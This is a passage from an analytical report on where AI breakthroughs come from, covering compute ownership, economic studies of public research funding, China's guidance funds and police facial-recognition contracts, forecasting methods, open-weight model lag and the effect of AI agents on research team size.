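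| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used more computing power than the AI laboratories of Google and Meta. OpenAI's computing power had grown about 17-fold in two years. Each remaining team in the Korean competition gets about 1,000 B200 chips, equivalent to about 2,300 H100s, and OpenAI was using more than 700 times as much.

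Their income has grown just as quickly. Extrapolating from sales at the time, Epoch AI estimates that the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The quarterly figure is about twice the $5 billion announced for the Genesis Mission.

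China's young companies are much smaller. Epoch found that the country's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI count as incumbents because of their size, the incumbents' total for 2025 rises from 37 notable models to 68, and the total for all others falls from 43 to 12. Both counts are defensible. The original count shows that a company founded since 2015 can overtake much older and richer ones. The revised count shows that few notable models now come from organisations that are still small, which matters more for judging what a new team could achieve today.

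### Who owns the computing power

Governments used to own most of the largest machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers, defined as systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. Companies' share of the total computing power rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in March 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The rest had mixed owners or was privately owned with more than a quarter of its funding from a government.

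In 2019 the leading system was Summit, which had about 28,000 chips and belonged to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 newer chips and hardware worth about $7 billion. The largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus and cost about $600 million.

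According to Epoch AI, public computing power grew 1.8-fold a year, which would make it about 34 times larger after six years. Private computing power grew 2.7-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues think companies pulled ahead because AI had become profitable and because they needed many more machines to serve their users.

The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. It is much more certain that companies hold the larger share, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. The data may therefore understate the private share.

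In newer figures, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures are not directly comparable with the 80%, because they include chips outside supercomputers and give the share held by these five companies, not by all private owners.

All five companies are older than OpenAI, so counting owners gives a very different result from counting models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, and that the data list rented chips under the company that owns them. Much of Anthropic's computing power comes from Amazon and Google, which also build competing models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre and part of a second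 one, for up to $15 billion a year. Young companies can reach the frontier without owning chips, but they must rent them from older or richer companies.

Governments and universities can rent chips too, so the fall in their share of ownership overstates their loss of access. But Pilz and colleagues point out that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can cost more than academic researchers can afford.

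Recent state spending may do little to raise the public share. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest, and these made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Epoch found that companies own most of the resulting computing power. A government can therefore pay for or arrange a data centre that is later counted as private.

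### Ideas and public money

Each model is counted for whoever built the finished system, not for the people whose ideas went into it. GPT-4 counts only for OpenAI, and the transformer would count as one of Google's 191 models. Tracing the ideas in recent models is also getting harder, because developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

The sector labels depend on where a model's authors work. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* counts a model as a collaboration if at least 30% of its authors come from companies and at least 30% from universities. The totals leave out a partner with a smaller share. This may be why the AI Index credits universities nine times in its chart of organisations but lists only one academic model and five joint ones.

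Our World in Data lists no category for governments, and its categories don't record who paid for a model. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects by an American think tank, describes SK Telecom's A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, as part of South Korea's state competition, with grants from two public agencies. But the model would count as industry, because SK Telecom bought the chips itself and its employees led the work. Switzerland's Apertus would count as academic. A national programme could therefore produce dozens of notable models without raising the count for any public category except universities.

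CNAS gives a better idea of how much governments are attempting. It found 185 state-backed AI projects by June 2026, about a third of which develop or adapt models. Developers were training a model from scratch in 21 projects, more than double the number at the end of 2024. All 21 were aiming below the frontier or had fallen short of it. American and Chinese companies had built nearly all the top-ranked models.

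This is some evidence against national programmes as a route to the frontier, and it includes projects that would never appear in a list of successes. But most of these governments are aiming for sovereignty, which is easier than reaching the frontier, and there is no similar list of failed start-ups to compare them with.

### Secret systems

Epoch lists a model only if there is reliable evidence that it exists, so a model that a government has kept secret cannot appear. Chip data are only slightly more helpful. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If the five largest owners had 71% of them, everyone else had nearly six million, more than three times as many as OpenAI was using. Most of these probably belong to Chinese companies, smaller cloud providers and xAI, but Epoch cannot identify the owner of every chip. Chinese organisations also stopped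 reporting their supercomputers to the Top500, the main public ranking, in 2022.

A government programme on OpenAI's scale would still be hard to hide, because it would need more than a gigawatt of electricity as well as the chips. A government could much more easily adapt an existing company's model in secret. That takes far fewer chips, and it would probably not show up in the model lists or the ownership data.

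## Economic studies of public money in AI

Counts of AI models show who built each one, but rarely who paid for the research behind it. Economists have studied public funding in two ways. Some trace it through documents, for example from a patent to a scientific article it cites, and from that article to the government agency named in its acknowledgements. Others compare companies or inventors who got government support with similar ones who did not. Both kinds of study cover thousands of cases, including many failures, so survivorship bias is a smaller problem than in histories of famous breakthroughs. But they measure patents, citations, software and growth, and none directly measures breakthroughs at the frontier of AI.

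### Patents that cite federal research

In a 2019 paper in Science, Fleming, Greene and colleagues examined every US patent issued to American inventors since 1926. They counted a patent as relying on federal research if the government owned it, if it acknowledged government support, or if it cited a paper or an earlier patent that acknowledged such support. The share of patents that met this definition peaked at 30.0% in 2011 and was 28.2%, or 45,220 patents, in 2017.

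A patent counts as relying on federal research if it cites even one federally funded paper. For example, a start-up's patent on a way to shrink neural networks would count if it cited a university paper that acknowledges funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF). It would count even if the paper were one of 40 works cited and the inventors had never read it, since lawyers and patent examiners also add citations.

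Between 1976 and 2016, 34.6% of patents from companies with venture capital cited federal research, compared with 21.7% of all company patents. Fleming and colleagues suggest this is because young companies can't afford much research of their own. If so, independent teams often build on publicly funded research, and breakthroughs can't always be credited to just one of them. But these percentages are unadjusted, and venture capital favours fields such as biotechnology, where patents cite a lot of science.

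Patents that relied on federal research were also more influential. Among company patents granted in 2010, they received an average of 6.33 citations from other patents within five years, while the rest received 4.42. A difference remained when the researchers matched patents with similar ones from the same period.

### Why a link is not proof of need

Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say what inventors would have done without federal research. Suppose 30 out of 100 patents cite it, but companies or foreign governments would have paid for two-thirds of that research if the American government had not. Only ten of the patents would then have needed federal money, or fewer if some inventors didn't need the research they cited. The matched comparison doesn't solve this problem, because companies may cite public research more often when they are working on an important problem,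 and patents on important problems get more citations anyway.

Other errors lead the researchers to understate the role of public money. They counted only direct links, so they missed patents that cite privately funded papers that drew on public research. They also missed people trained with government grants and inventions that companies kept secret.

These omissions are particularly large for AI. Few recent patents would cite the early AI research that ARPA's grants paid for in the 1960s. The figures also cover only American federal money, so they leave out Canada's support for Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks. The share of inventions that needed public money could therefore be higher or lower than 30%.

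### Government-backed patents and economic growth

Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *The Public Origins of American Innovation*, studied what happens to the whole economy after an increase in publicly funded invention. They sorted more than 7 million US patents by who funded the research and who owned the patent. Private organisations both funded and owned about 97%. The government funded 2% that belonged to companies, universities or other private owners, and both funded and owned the remaining 1%.

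They then used quarterly data from 1950 to 2015 to estimate an equation of this form:

y(t + h) − y(t − 1) = α + β x(t) + controls + error

Here y is GDP or productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital), and x is the number of patents filed in quarter t. The controls include recent growth, share prices, interest rates, research spending and other kinds of patents. The coefficient β therefore estimates how y changes h quarters after an unexpected rise in filings. The researchers repeated the calculation for every h up to ten years.

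One study estimated the effects of a surge in government-funded, privately owned patents large enough to raise total patenting by 1%. GDP and productivity rose gradually, by about 0.2% after eight or nine years. The same number of privately funded patents added no more than 0.1%. However, government-funded, privately owned patents are so rare that a surge of this size would increase their number by about half.

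The most quoted result is that this 2% of patents explains about 20% of medium-term fluctuations in GDP and productivity. *Who really drives innovation?*, a summary of the research from London Business School, where two of the researchers work, gives the figure as 20% of productivity growth, which is a different claim. If growth varies between 1% and 3% a year around an average of 2%, the research helps explain the variation but does not show where a fifth of the average came from.

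Patents backed by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the NSF had the strongest links with later growth, and the link was weaker for the Department of Defense. Universities and research institutes had the strongest link per patent. Start-ups' patents were followed by more growth than those of established companies, but only when the start-ups had public funding. These results favour grants to researchers over programmes that officials direct, but the comparison is imperfect because the NIH funds medicine and the Department of Defense's total combines DARPA's projects with all other military inventions.

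Gazzani and colleagues also roughly estimated that each public dollar spent on research returns about $8.90 of GDP, and each private dollar about $4.70. The ranges are wide and overlap, running from $4.60 to $13 for public money and from $1.20 to $8.20 for private money. The estimate assumes a 15-year gap between spending and patents. A retitled version of the paper, *Where Do Technology Shocks Come From?*, likewise puts the benefit to society from public research at about twice that from private research.

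The main concern is that something else may have caused both the patents and the growth. For example, a promising discovery could attract government grants and private investment at the same time. The researchers tried to rule this out by using changes in federal agencies' research budgets over the previous ten years to predict patenting, and got similar results. The small sample is harder to fix. The 66 years of data contain only about eight separate eight-year periods, which is not many for estimating what happens eight years after a surge. The data also end two years before Google published the transformer, and they describe the whole American economy, of which AI was then a tiny part.

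### AI papers with company funding

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) uses acknowledgements to identify who funded AI papers. Its data cover 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences, up to 2022.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Average age of the work cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 4.79 years |
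| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 4.92 years |
| None found | 19,820 | 10 | 5.03 years |

Public and non-profit funders supported about half of the papers, and companies supported about a tenth. But companies made 92% of the notable models from 2025 on Epoch AI's list. Public money still pays for a large part of AI research, but for few leading models.

The typical company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the typical paper with public or non-profit funding. This doesn't show that the money made the papers better, because companies can choose researchers who are already well known and may also give them chips and software that other researchers lack. The link between funding and citations was also weak, with a correlation of 0.133. Squaring the correlation shows that funding explains less than 2% of the variation in citations, not 13.3% as Gnewuch and Ruas state.

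The study also reports that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones. These percentages are misleading because the threshold for each group was its own h-index, the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while one with public or non-profit funding needed 893. Large groups tend to have a higher h-index, so this method makes a small group look better, and the medians are a fairer comparison.

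The evidence that company-funded research is insular is even weaker. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers only about two percentage points more than average. Papers with public or non-profit funding favoured their own group more strongly, and so did unfunded papers. Company-funded papers cited work that was only three months newer than the work unfunded papers cited.

Acknowledgements are also an unreliable guide to company research. Google's employees have little reason to list Google as a funder, so some of the papers counted as unfunded are probably company work. The data leave out NeurIPS papers, including those on AlexNet and the transformer, because the database did not cover that conference. They also leave out technical reports that companies such as OpenAI publish on their own websites.

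### China's government guidance funds

Chinese government guidance funds are state investment funds that buy stakes in companies in favoured industries. Unlike a grant agency, a guidance fund makes money if the companies do well. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), Beraja, Peng and colleagues compared companies backed by these funds with those backed by private venture capital or by neither.

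The researchers identified 1,863 government funds, which had invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies by 2023. Tracing the money was difficult because the funds often invest in other funds, which may do the same. The researchers followed it through as many as four layers of ownership.

State investment went to 9,623 Chinese AI companies, although Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the research, implies that it reached 1.4 million. The larger figure counts all registered Chinese companies whose business descriptions include terms such as "big data", "robotics" or "automation". Many of the 9,623 have nothing to do with building frontier models.

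At the time of first investment, the AI companies that private investors chose had produced about three times as much software, on average, as those that government funds chose. But by the end of 2023, the state-backed companies had increased their software output by about 500%, a larger percentage increase than the privately backed companies achieved.

Some of this difference comes from the state-backed companies' low starting point. Suppose a state-backed company goes from two products to 12, while a privately backed one goes from six to 24. The state-backed company has grown by 500% and the privately backed one by 300%, but the privately backed one has added 18 products, compared with ten for the state-backed one. In the real data, too, privately backed companies had produced more software in total by 2023.

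Officials may be good at spotting companies that private investors overlook. Private funds cluster in China's rich coastal provinces, whereas government funds are spread more evenly. Companies with an investor from their own region also did better than those with investors from elsewhere, although they had looked no better beforehand. This was true for both state and private investors, which suggests that local knowledge helps. State-backed companies may also have grown because officials bought their products or made it easier for them to do business. The comparison cannot separate the effect of choosing good companies from the effect of helping them afterwards.

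Both the state and private funds had invested in 4,115 of the companies, and in about 71% of these the state invested first. Private investors were especially likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly rather than through another fund. Beraja and colleagues infer that private investors learn something from the state's choice. Investors may learn that the company is good, or only that it has government connections, which are valuable in China for other reasons.

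The 71% also leaves out the 5,508 state-backed AI companies, 57% of the total, that had no private venture capital in the data. If the 71% holds for all companies with both kinds of investor, the state invested first and private investors followed in only about three in ten of all the AI companies it backed. That is much less impressive than 71%, though it could still be a good record for risky investments.

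Mariana Mazzucato's account of a state that takes early risks fits these companies better than it fits DeepSeek, where state investors arrived after the breakthroughs. DeepSeek also shows that averages are a poor guide to companies at the frontier. The government funds invested about $19 million per AI company, roughly an eighth of what High-Flyer spent on the chips that DeepSeek later used. A policy can help thousands of software companies grow without giving any of them enough computing power to train a leading model.

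The researchers say that more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the spending. They describe what happened to companies that different investors chose to fund, rather than companies that received money at random.

### Police contracts for facial recognition

Governments can also help AI companies by buying from them. A company that supplies facial recognition to a Chinese police department may get access to huge amounts of street-camera video. It can use the video to improve its system, then adapt the system for shops or other private customers. One contract in Heilongjiang Province required a system that could handle at least 30 million face images.

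But police work could keep a company's engineers too busy to develop anything else. To find out which effect is larger, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, matched a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They then counted the software products each company registered before and after its first contract with a police or other public security agency.

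The researchers compared two groups of companies that both had contracts. One group's first contract was in an area with more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and the other's was in an area with fewer. Comparing companies with and without contracts would not have separated the value of the data from that of the money and political connections. The table shows the estimated increase in the number of products three years after the contract.

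| Type of software | Fewer cameras | More cameras | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For private customers | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| For government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

Companies in both groups produced more software after their contracts, but the increase was larger for those with access to more video. The difference was 1.9 commercial products, or 20.2% of their output before the contract. For government software, the difference was 51.9%. Police work evidently did not crowd out commercial products.

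This is the most convincing of the comparisons, because both groups got the same general kind of support. The biggest risk is that the contracts offering more data went to better companies. Those companies were older, had more capital and had already produced an average of 27.4 products, compared with 21.2 for the other group. But their output had not been growing any faster beforehand, so a difference in quality is less likely to explain what happened next. A police department might still have picked a company because it was about to release several good products.

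The measurements also contain some error. The researchers trained a neural network to sort products by intended customer, and its typical accuracy was 72%. The number of products is a weak measure of their originality, because a new system for tracking shoppers counts the same as a far better way to recognise faces.

The result may not apply to language models, which learn mostly from text that companies can collect without a government contract. The closest parallel among the major breakthroughs is AlphaFold 2, which also depended on government-funded data. But that data, the Protein Data Bank, was free for anyone to download, whereas only contractors could use the police video. Collecting the video also meant watching people in public on a vast scale. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2021) argue that such contracts both encourage innovation and strengthen China's government.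 Many countries would not want to copy that policy even if it encouraged innovation.

### National AI policies in 42 countries

In the broadest comparison, *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues linked national AI policies in 42 countries to almost 1.6 million AI patent applications from 2006 to 2019. They examined whether inventors changed their work after their country adopted its first such policy.

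The researchers compared inventors in each country that adopted a policy with inventors in countries that had not adopted one yet or never did. They followed inventors from five years before the policy to up to eight years after it, and compared each inventor with his or her own earlier record. The estimated effect is the change among inventors in the adopting country minus the change among inventors in the comparison countries over the same period.

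The study measured novelty by comparing the text of each patent with that of other AI patents from around the same time. A patent that resembled few or none of the others counted as novel. After a national policy, inventors filed a greater number of novel patents, and these made up a larger share of their patents. But they filed fewer patents overall, and their patents received fewer citations on average.

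These declines are relative to other countries. Suppose inventors in a country with a policy go from 1.0 to 1.2 patents a year, while those elsewhere go from 1.0 to 1.4. This counts as a fall of 0.2, although both groups filed more. Output in the countries with policies kept growing, but more slowly. It began to recover relative to other countries about three years after the policy, especially for the most successful patents.

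In an earlier version of the research, *Innovation Policy and Inventors' Productivity*, the same economists found that novel patents were more likely than others to receive no citations, but also more likely to be among the 1% most cited. This suggests a policy that encourages novelty will produce more failures and more great successes. However, the finding covers novel patents in general, whatever led to them, so it is not a direct measure of the policies' effects.

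The two versions present much the same findings differently. The earlier one leads with the fall in output and suggests that governments made it worse by failing to identify the best projects. The later one leads with novelty and calls the policies effective at encouraging risky work. Both interpretations could be right. The economists also examined American patents that acknowledged government funding, and most did not become breakthroughs. One would expect that result whether the funder was taking risks or choosing badly.

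The greatest threat to the conclusion is that governments chose when to adopt their policies. Liu and colleagues argue that a government could hardly have timed its policy to coincide with a fall in inventors' output, and they found little sign of a fall beforehand. This defence is reasonable for the result on output but less convincing for novelty, because the success of neural networks after 2012 could have led governments to write AI plans and inventors to try new subjects at the same time. Both may have happened sooner in countries with strong AI researchers.

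It is also hard to say which kind of policy works, because the researchers treat everything from research grants to shared computing centres as one event, the arrival of a country's first national AI policy. For the United States, that was a robotics initiative in 2011. China's main AI plan came out in 2017, so the data include only about two years of its effects. In many European countries both novelty and output fell. The researchers think this may be due to those countries' emphasis on rules and guidance, but comparisons between a few countries are weak evidence for that.

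### Average results and rare breakthroughs

These studies mostly measure averages, and breakthroughs are exceptions. If each of the 9,623 companies in the guidance-fund study made 20 software products, and one of them then made 1,000 instead, the average would rise only from 20 to 20.1. A state fund could therefore find the next DeepSeek without noticeably improving its average result. A large improvement in the average also wouldn't mean that the fund had found such a company.

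Counts of patent applications and software products also obscure exceptional work. Google's patent application for the transformer would be one of almost 1.6 million in the study of national policies, and DeepSeek's R1 would be one entry in a count of software products.

Gazzani and colleagues ranked patents by an index that favours those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, a sign that others followed their lead. Publicly funded patents were about 3% of the total but more than 14% of the top 0.1%, so public money seems to play a larger part in very influential inventions than in ordinary ones. But with 7 million patents in total, the top 0.1% includes about 7,000 inventions from every field of technology, and very few of them changed their field as much as the transformer changed AI.

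## What the evidence means for forecasting AI progress

Where breakthroughs come from affects how hard it is to predict when AI systems will reach some level of ability and which group will get them there. If breakthroughs come mainly from scale, a forecaster can track chips and budgets, and the richest developers are likely to get there first. If they come from many small teams with different ideas, budgets are a poor guide to which team will succeed, but the number of teams helps to predict how often one of them will. If they come from national programmes, the forecaster mostly has to judge whether the planners picked the right direction.

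### Forty teams and one shared assumption

A hypothetical example shows why the pace can be easier to predict than the winner. Suppose 40 teams each have a 2% chance of a breakthrough in any year, and their chances are independent. All 40 fail with probability 0.98⁴⁰, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

The chance that some team will succeed within three years is 91%, even though any particular team has only a 2% chance.

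Now suppose all 40 teams rely on the same assumption, such as that one programming language suits every problem, and that it has a 50% chance of being wrong. If it is right, each team has a 4% chance a year. If it is wrong, none of them can succeed. Each team's overall chance is still 2%, and the expected number of breakthroughs is still 0.8 in the first year. But the chance of at least one is now

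0.5 × (1 − 0.96⁴⁰) ≈ 40%

The difference grows with time, provided nobody abandons the assumption.

| Chance of at least one breakthrough within | One year | Three years | Ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 independent teams | 55% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| 40 teams with a shared assumption | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Extra teams can't raise the second row above 50% either, because they would fail together. A national programme with one technical direction resembles this case, however many groups it pays. In Japan's Fifth Generation project, for example, engineers from rival companies all worked on logic programming.

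Companies with different owners can still pursue the same approach. Private investors in the 1980s also backed expert systems and Lisp machines. Nearly all of today's leading language models use the transformer, so the 43 notable models that young companies made in 2025 represent far fewer than 43 independent attempts. A start-up working on something other than language models, such as AMI Labs, may therefore add more to the field's chances of a breakthrough than another language model company with the same odds of success.

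Actual progress looks partly like the independent case. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the top score has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024, while the lead passed from OpenAI to Google in March 2025 and back to OpenAI a few weeks later. But it was not very hard to guess which company would lead, since OpenAI set most of the records.

The line also became steeper when reasoning models arrived. The index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Extending the slower rate from September 2024 would have given a predicted top score of about 148 in July 2026, but the actual record was 162.5. A steady trend is useful for forecasting until somebody finds a new method, but it can't show when that will happen.

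### Forecasts from compute and spending

The main alternative is to forecast from inputs. A forecaster estimates how fast training compute will grow, then uses past models to estimate how much ability the extra compute will add. OpenAI could do this before GPT-3 because of the Kaplan group's measurements. Mertens and colleagues found a close link between compute and performance at the frontier, which suggests the method still works well there.

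Ranking laboratories by hardware works best when scale decides the outcome, and it can also narrow down the likely winners. It would have been useless for predicting AlexNet in 2011, because a team with two gaming graphics cards would not have stood out.

Even when scale is decisive, the forecast depends on how long spending can keep growing. Training compute increases 125-fold in three years if it grows fivefold a year, but only 27-fold if it grows threefold a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in both training compute and research staff to slow, which would slow progress unless AI takes over enough of the research to compensate.

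### Could anyone have predicted DeepSeek?

After R1 came out, some analysts looked for earlier signs that could have pointed to DeepSeek's success. The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* argues that government recognition, closeness to leading research institutions and a network of capable affiliates may have made the company's success predictable. It forecasts that the next such surprise will come from a company with similar connections.

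Most of these indicators were visible before January 2025. The table adds how many others had them, where Jamestown gives a number.

| Indicator | When it was visible | Who else had it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National "high-tech enterprise" status for an affiliate, High-Flyer Technology | 2020 and 2023 | 8,463 companies in Zhejiang province got it in 2020, and 13,191 in 2023 |
| A Hangzhou city award for innovative small and medium-sized companies | By February 2024 | 1,273 other companies |
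| A role in drafting a national data security standard | 2023, according to Jamestown | 29 other organisations |
| A research site in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district | November 2023 | Google, Intel and part of Alibaba shared the address |
| More than 1 billion yuan spent on computing clusters | By 2021 | No count, but probably few companies |

High-tech status and the role in drafting the standard are almost useless for forecasting. An analyst tracking companies with high-tech status in 2023 would have had more than 13,000 candidates in Zhejiang province alone. The drafting role narrows the field to 30 organisations, but the standard covered automated decisions that use personal information, which has little to do with training a language model. Jamestown also dates the standards plan to March 2023, two months before DeepSeek's Beijing company existed, so it is unclear when an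 outsider could have noticed the connection.

The computing clusters were a much better clue. High-Flyer described them on its website and on WeChat, and very few hedge funds owned 10,000 AI chips. In July 2024 a Chinese newspaper reported that High-Flyer might have put another 3 billion yuan (about $410 million) into DeepSeek. Jamestown gives both sums in a note and concentrates on official recognition and connections, but the money seems more informative than anything in the main list. The V3 report, published a month before R1, was even more informative.

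Jamestown drew its indicators from a company that had already succeeded, so the list has the same survivorship bias as a history of famous start-ups. To test it properly, someone would have to fix the indicators in advance, apply them to every Chinese AI company, and count both the matching companies that produced no breakthrough and the breakthroughs from companies that didn't match.

A less specific forecast would have been much easier. In late 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that some Chinese company would soon build a reasoning model close to OpenAI's o1. Moonshot announced one on the same day as DeepSeek, so the forecast would have come true even if Liang Wenfeng had never founded DeepSeek.

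### How quickly advances spread

For many purposes, how soon others can use an advance matters more than who makes it. Anyone with suitable hardware can run open-weight models, so their lag behind the leading models is a reasonable measure of this delay.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score to when the open model's weights became public. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, counting from the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind.

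The lag keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best one on 3 December 2026, 29 days after its release, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which uses a different index, puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. It also gives the gap as 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier usually gains 14 points a year and would need nearly seven months to gain 8, so closed models must have been improving unusually fast in early 2026.

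Open-weight models are further behind in some specialised skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best of them at cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind, and earlier models six to ten. The lag was also about seven months on an Epoch AI test of whether models can judge from photographs how well someone has assembled IKEA furniture.

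If a company releases a closed model with a new ability today, a sensible first guess is that people will be able to download a comparable model in two to seven months. Making this guess doesn't require knowing which company will catch up. However, the lag is measured from the closed model's public release. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

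The estimate could also fail if the leaders stopped selling access to their best models. If American officials are right that distillation is important, the lag is short partly because followers can learn from those models, and it would lengthen if followers lost access. Losing access would matter less if followers mostly find the methods on their own.

### What AI agents do to team size

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are changing what a given number of people can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes their effect on the company's own researchers. According to The Rundown AI's summary, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose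 from 13% to 35%.

Results vary widely around the averages. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. Some of the overall improvement may also have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

OpenAI's survey of 101 people gives a rough estimate of how much agents add to a team. The median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. This suggests that six people with agents can do about as much as ten without them, so agents make a team effectively about 1.7 times as large. Counting the hours agents run gives a far larger number, because each researcher's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day. But much of that work may have been poor, and researchers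 OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and weak research judgement.

The effect can be much larger on a well-defined task. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer converted Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite its 535,496 lines of Zig by hand. He finished the rewrite in 11 days by supervising Anthropic's Claude. If a small team means four people, the work fell from about 1,000 working days to 11.

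Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern of Zig code into Rust. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the result, checked it for mistakes. Early on, the copies kept undoing one another's changes until Sumner banned the commands responsible.

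This worked so well partly because Bun already had a test suite with a million checks, which could show whether the new program behaved like the old one. Research on a new method rarely has a comparable test. A person still has to decide whether an idea is worth pursuing, as Sumner did here.

These results could mean that small teams will be able to do far more. Anyone can rent AI agents, and a start-up of ten people could now attempt software that once needed a department. If more groups can afford to try unusual ideas, breakthroughs should become more frequent and less likely to come from an obvious favourite.

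The evidence could also mean that agents will help whoever already has the most computing power. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, twenty researchers would use $12 million a year. OpenAI runs its own models at cost, but a start-up has to pay the list price. The Rundown AI says that laboratories can also use their new models internally before anyone else gets them. Bun fits this reading too, because Anthropic had bought the company in December 2025 and Sumner used a model that Anthropic had not yet released.

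Evidence from Anthropic makes the second reading more plausible for frontier models. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also did not compare Anthropic with smaller companies, which may have gained just as much.

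AI agents are also starting to contribute ideas. OpenAI's staff credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. If this continues, having the best unreleased model may become as important as having the best researchers.

The open-weight lag offers a way to choose between the two readings. If agents mainly help the leaders, the lag should widen. It hasn't clearly widened so far, although the leaders' private models may be further ahead than their public ones.

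Neither reading accounts for a possible loss of independence. If 40 start-ups ask the same two or three models which ideas to try, they may all get similar suggestions and make the same mistake. Each team's chance of success could rise while the teams become more like the second row of the table above.

### Forecasts of state takeover

Some forecasters expect governments to take over frontier AI before small teams or companies can build superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence safely, and that the government might work closely with existing companies under contract instead of nationalising them outright.

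*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario meant as a prediction, not a recommendation. In it, China nationalises its AI research in mid-2026 and gradually brings its best researchers together in one group. The American government becomes increasingly involved with the leading company, and by October 2027 its officials sit on a joint committee overseeing the company's work.

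China has not publicly merged its AI companies into a national programme. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba still compete with one another, and state investors bought into DeepSeek without merging it with another company. A secret programme is possible, but it would have to do without the companies' best-known researchers or hide their involvement.

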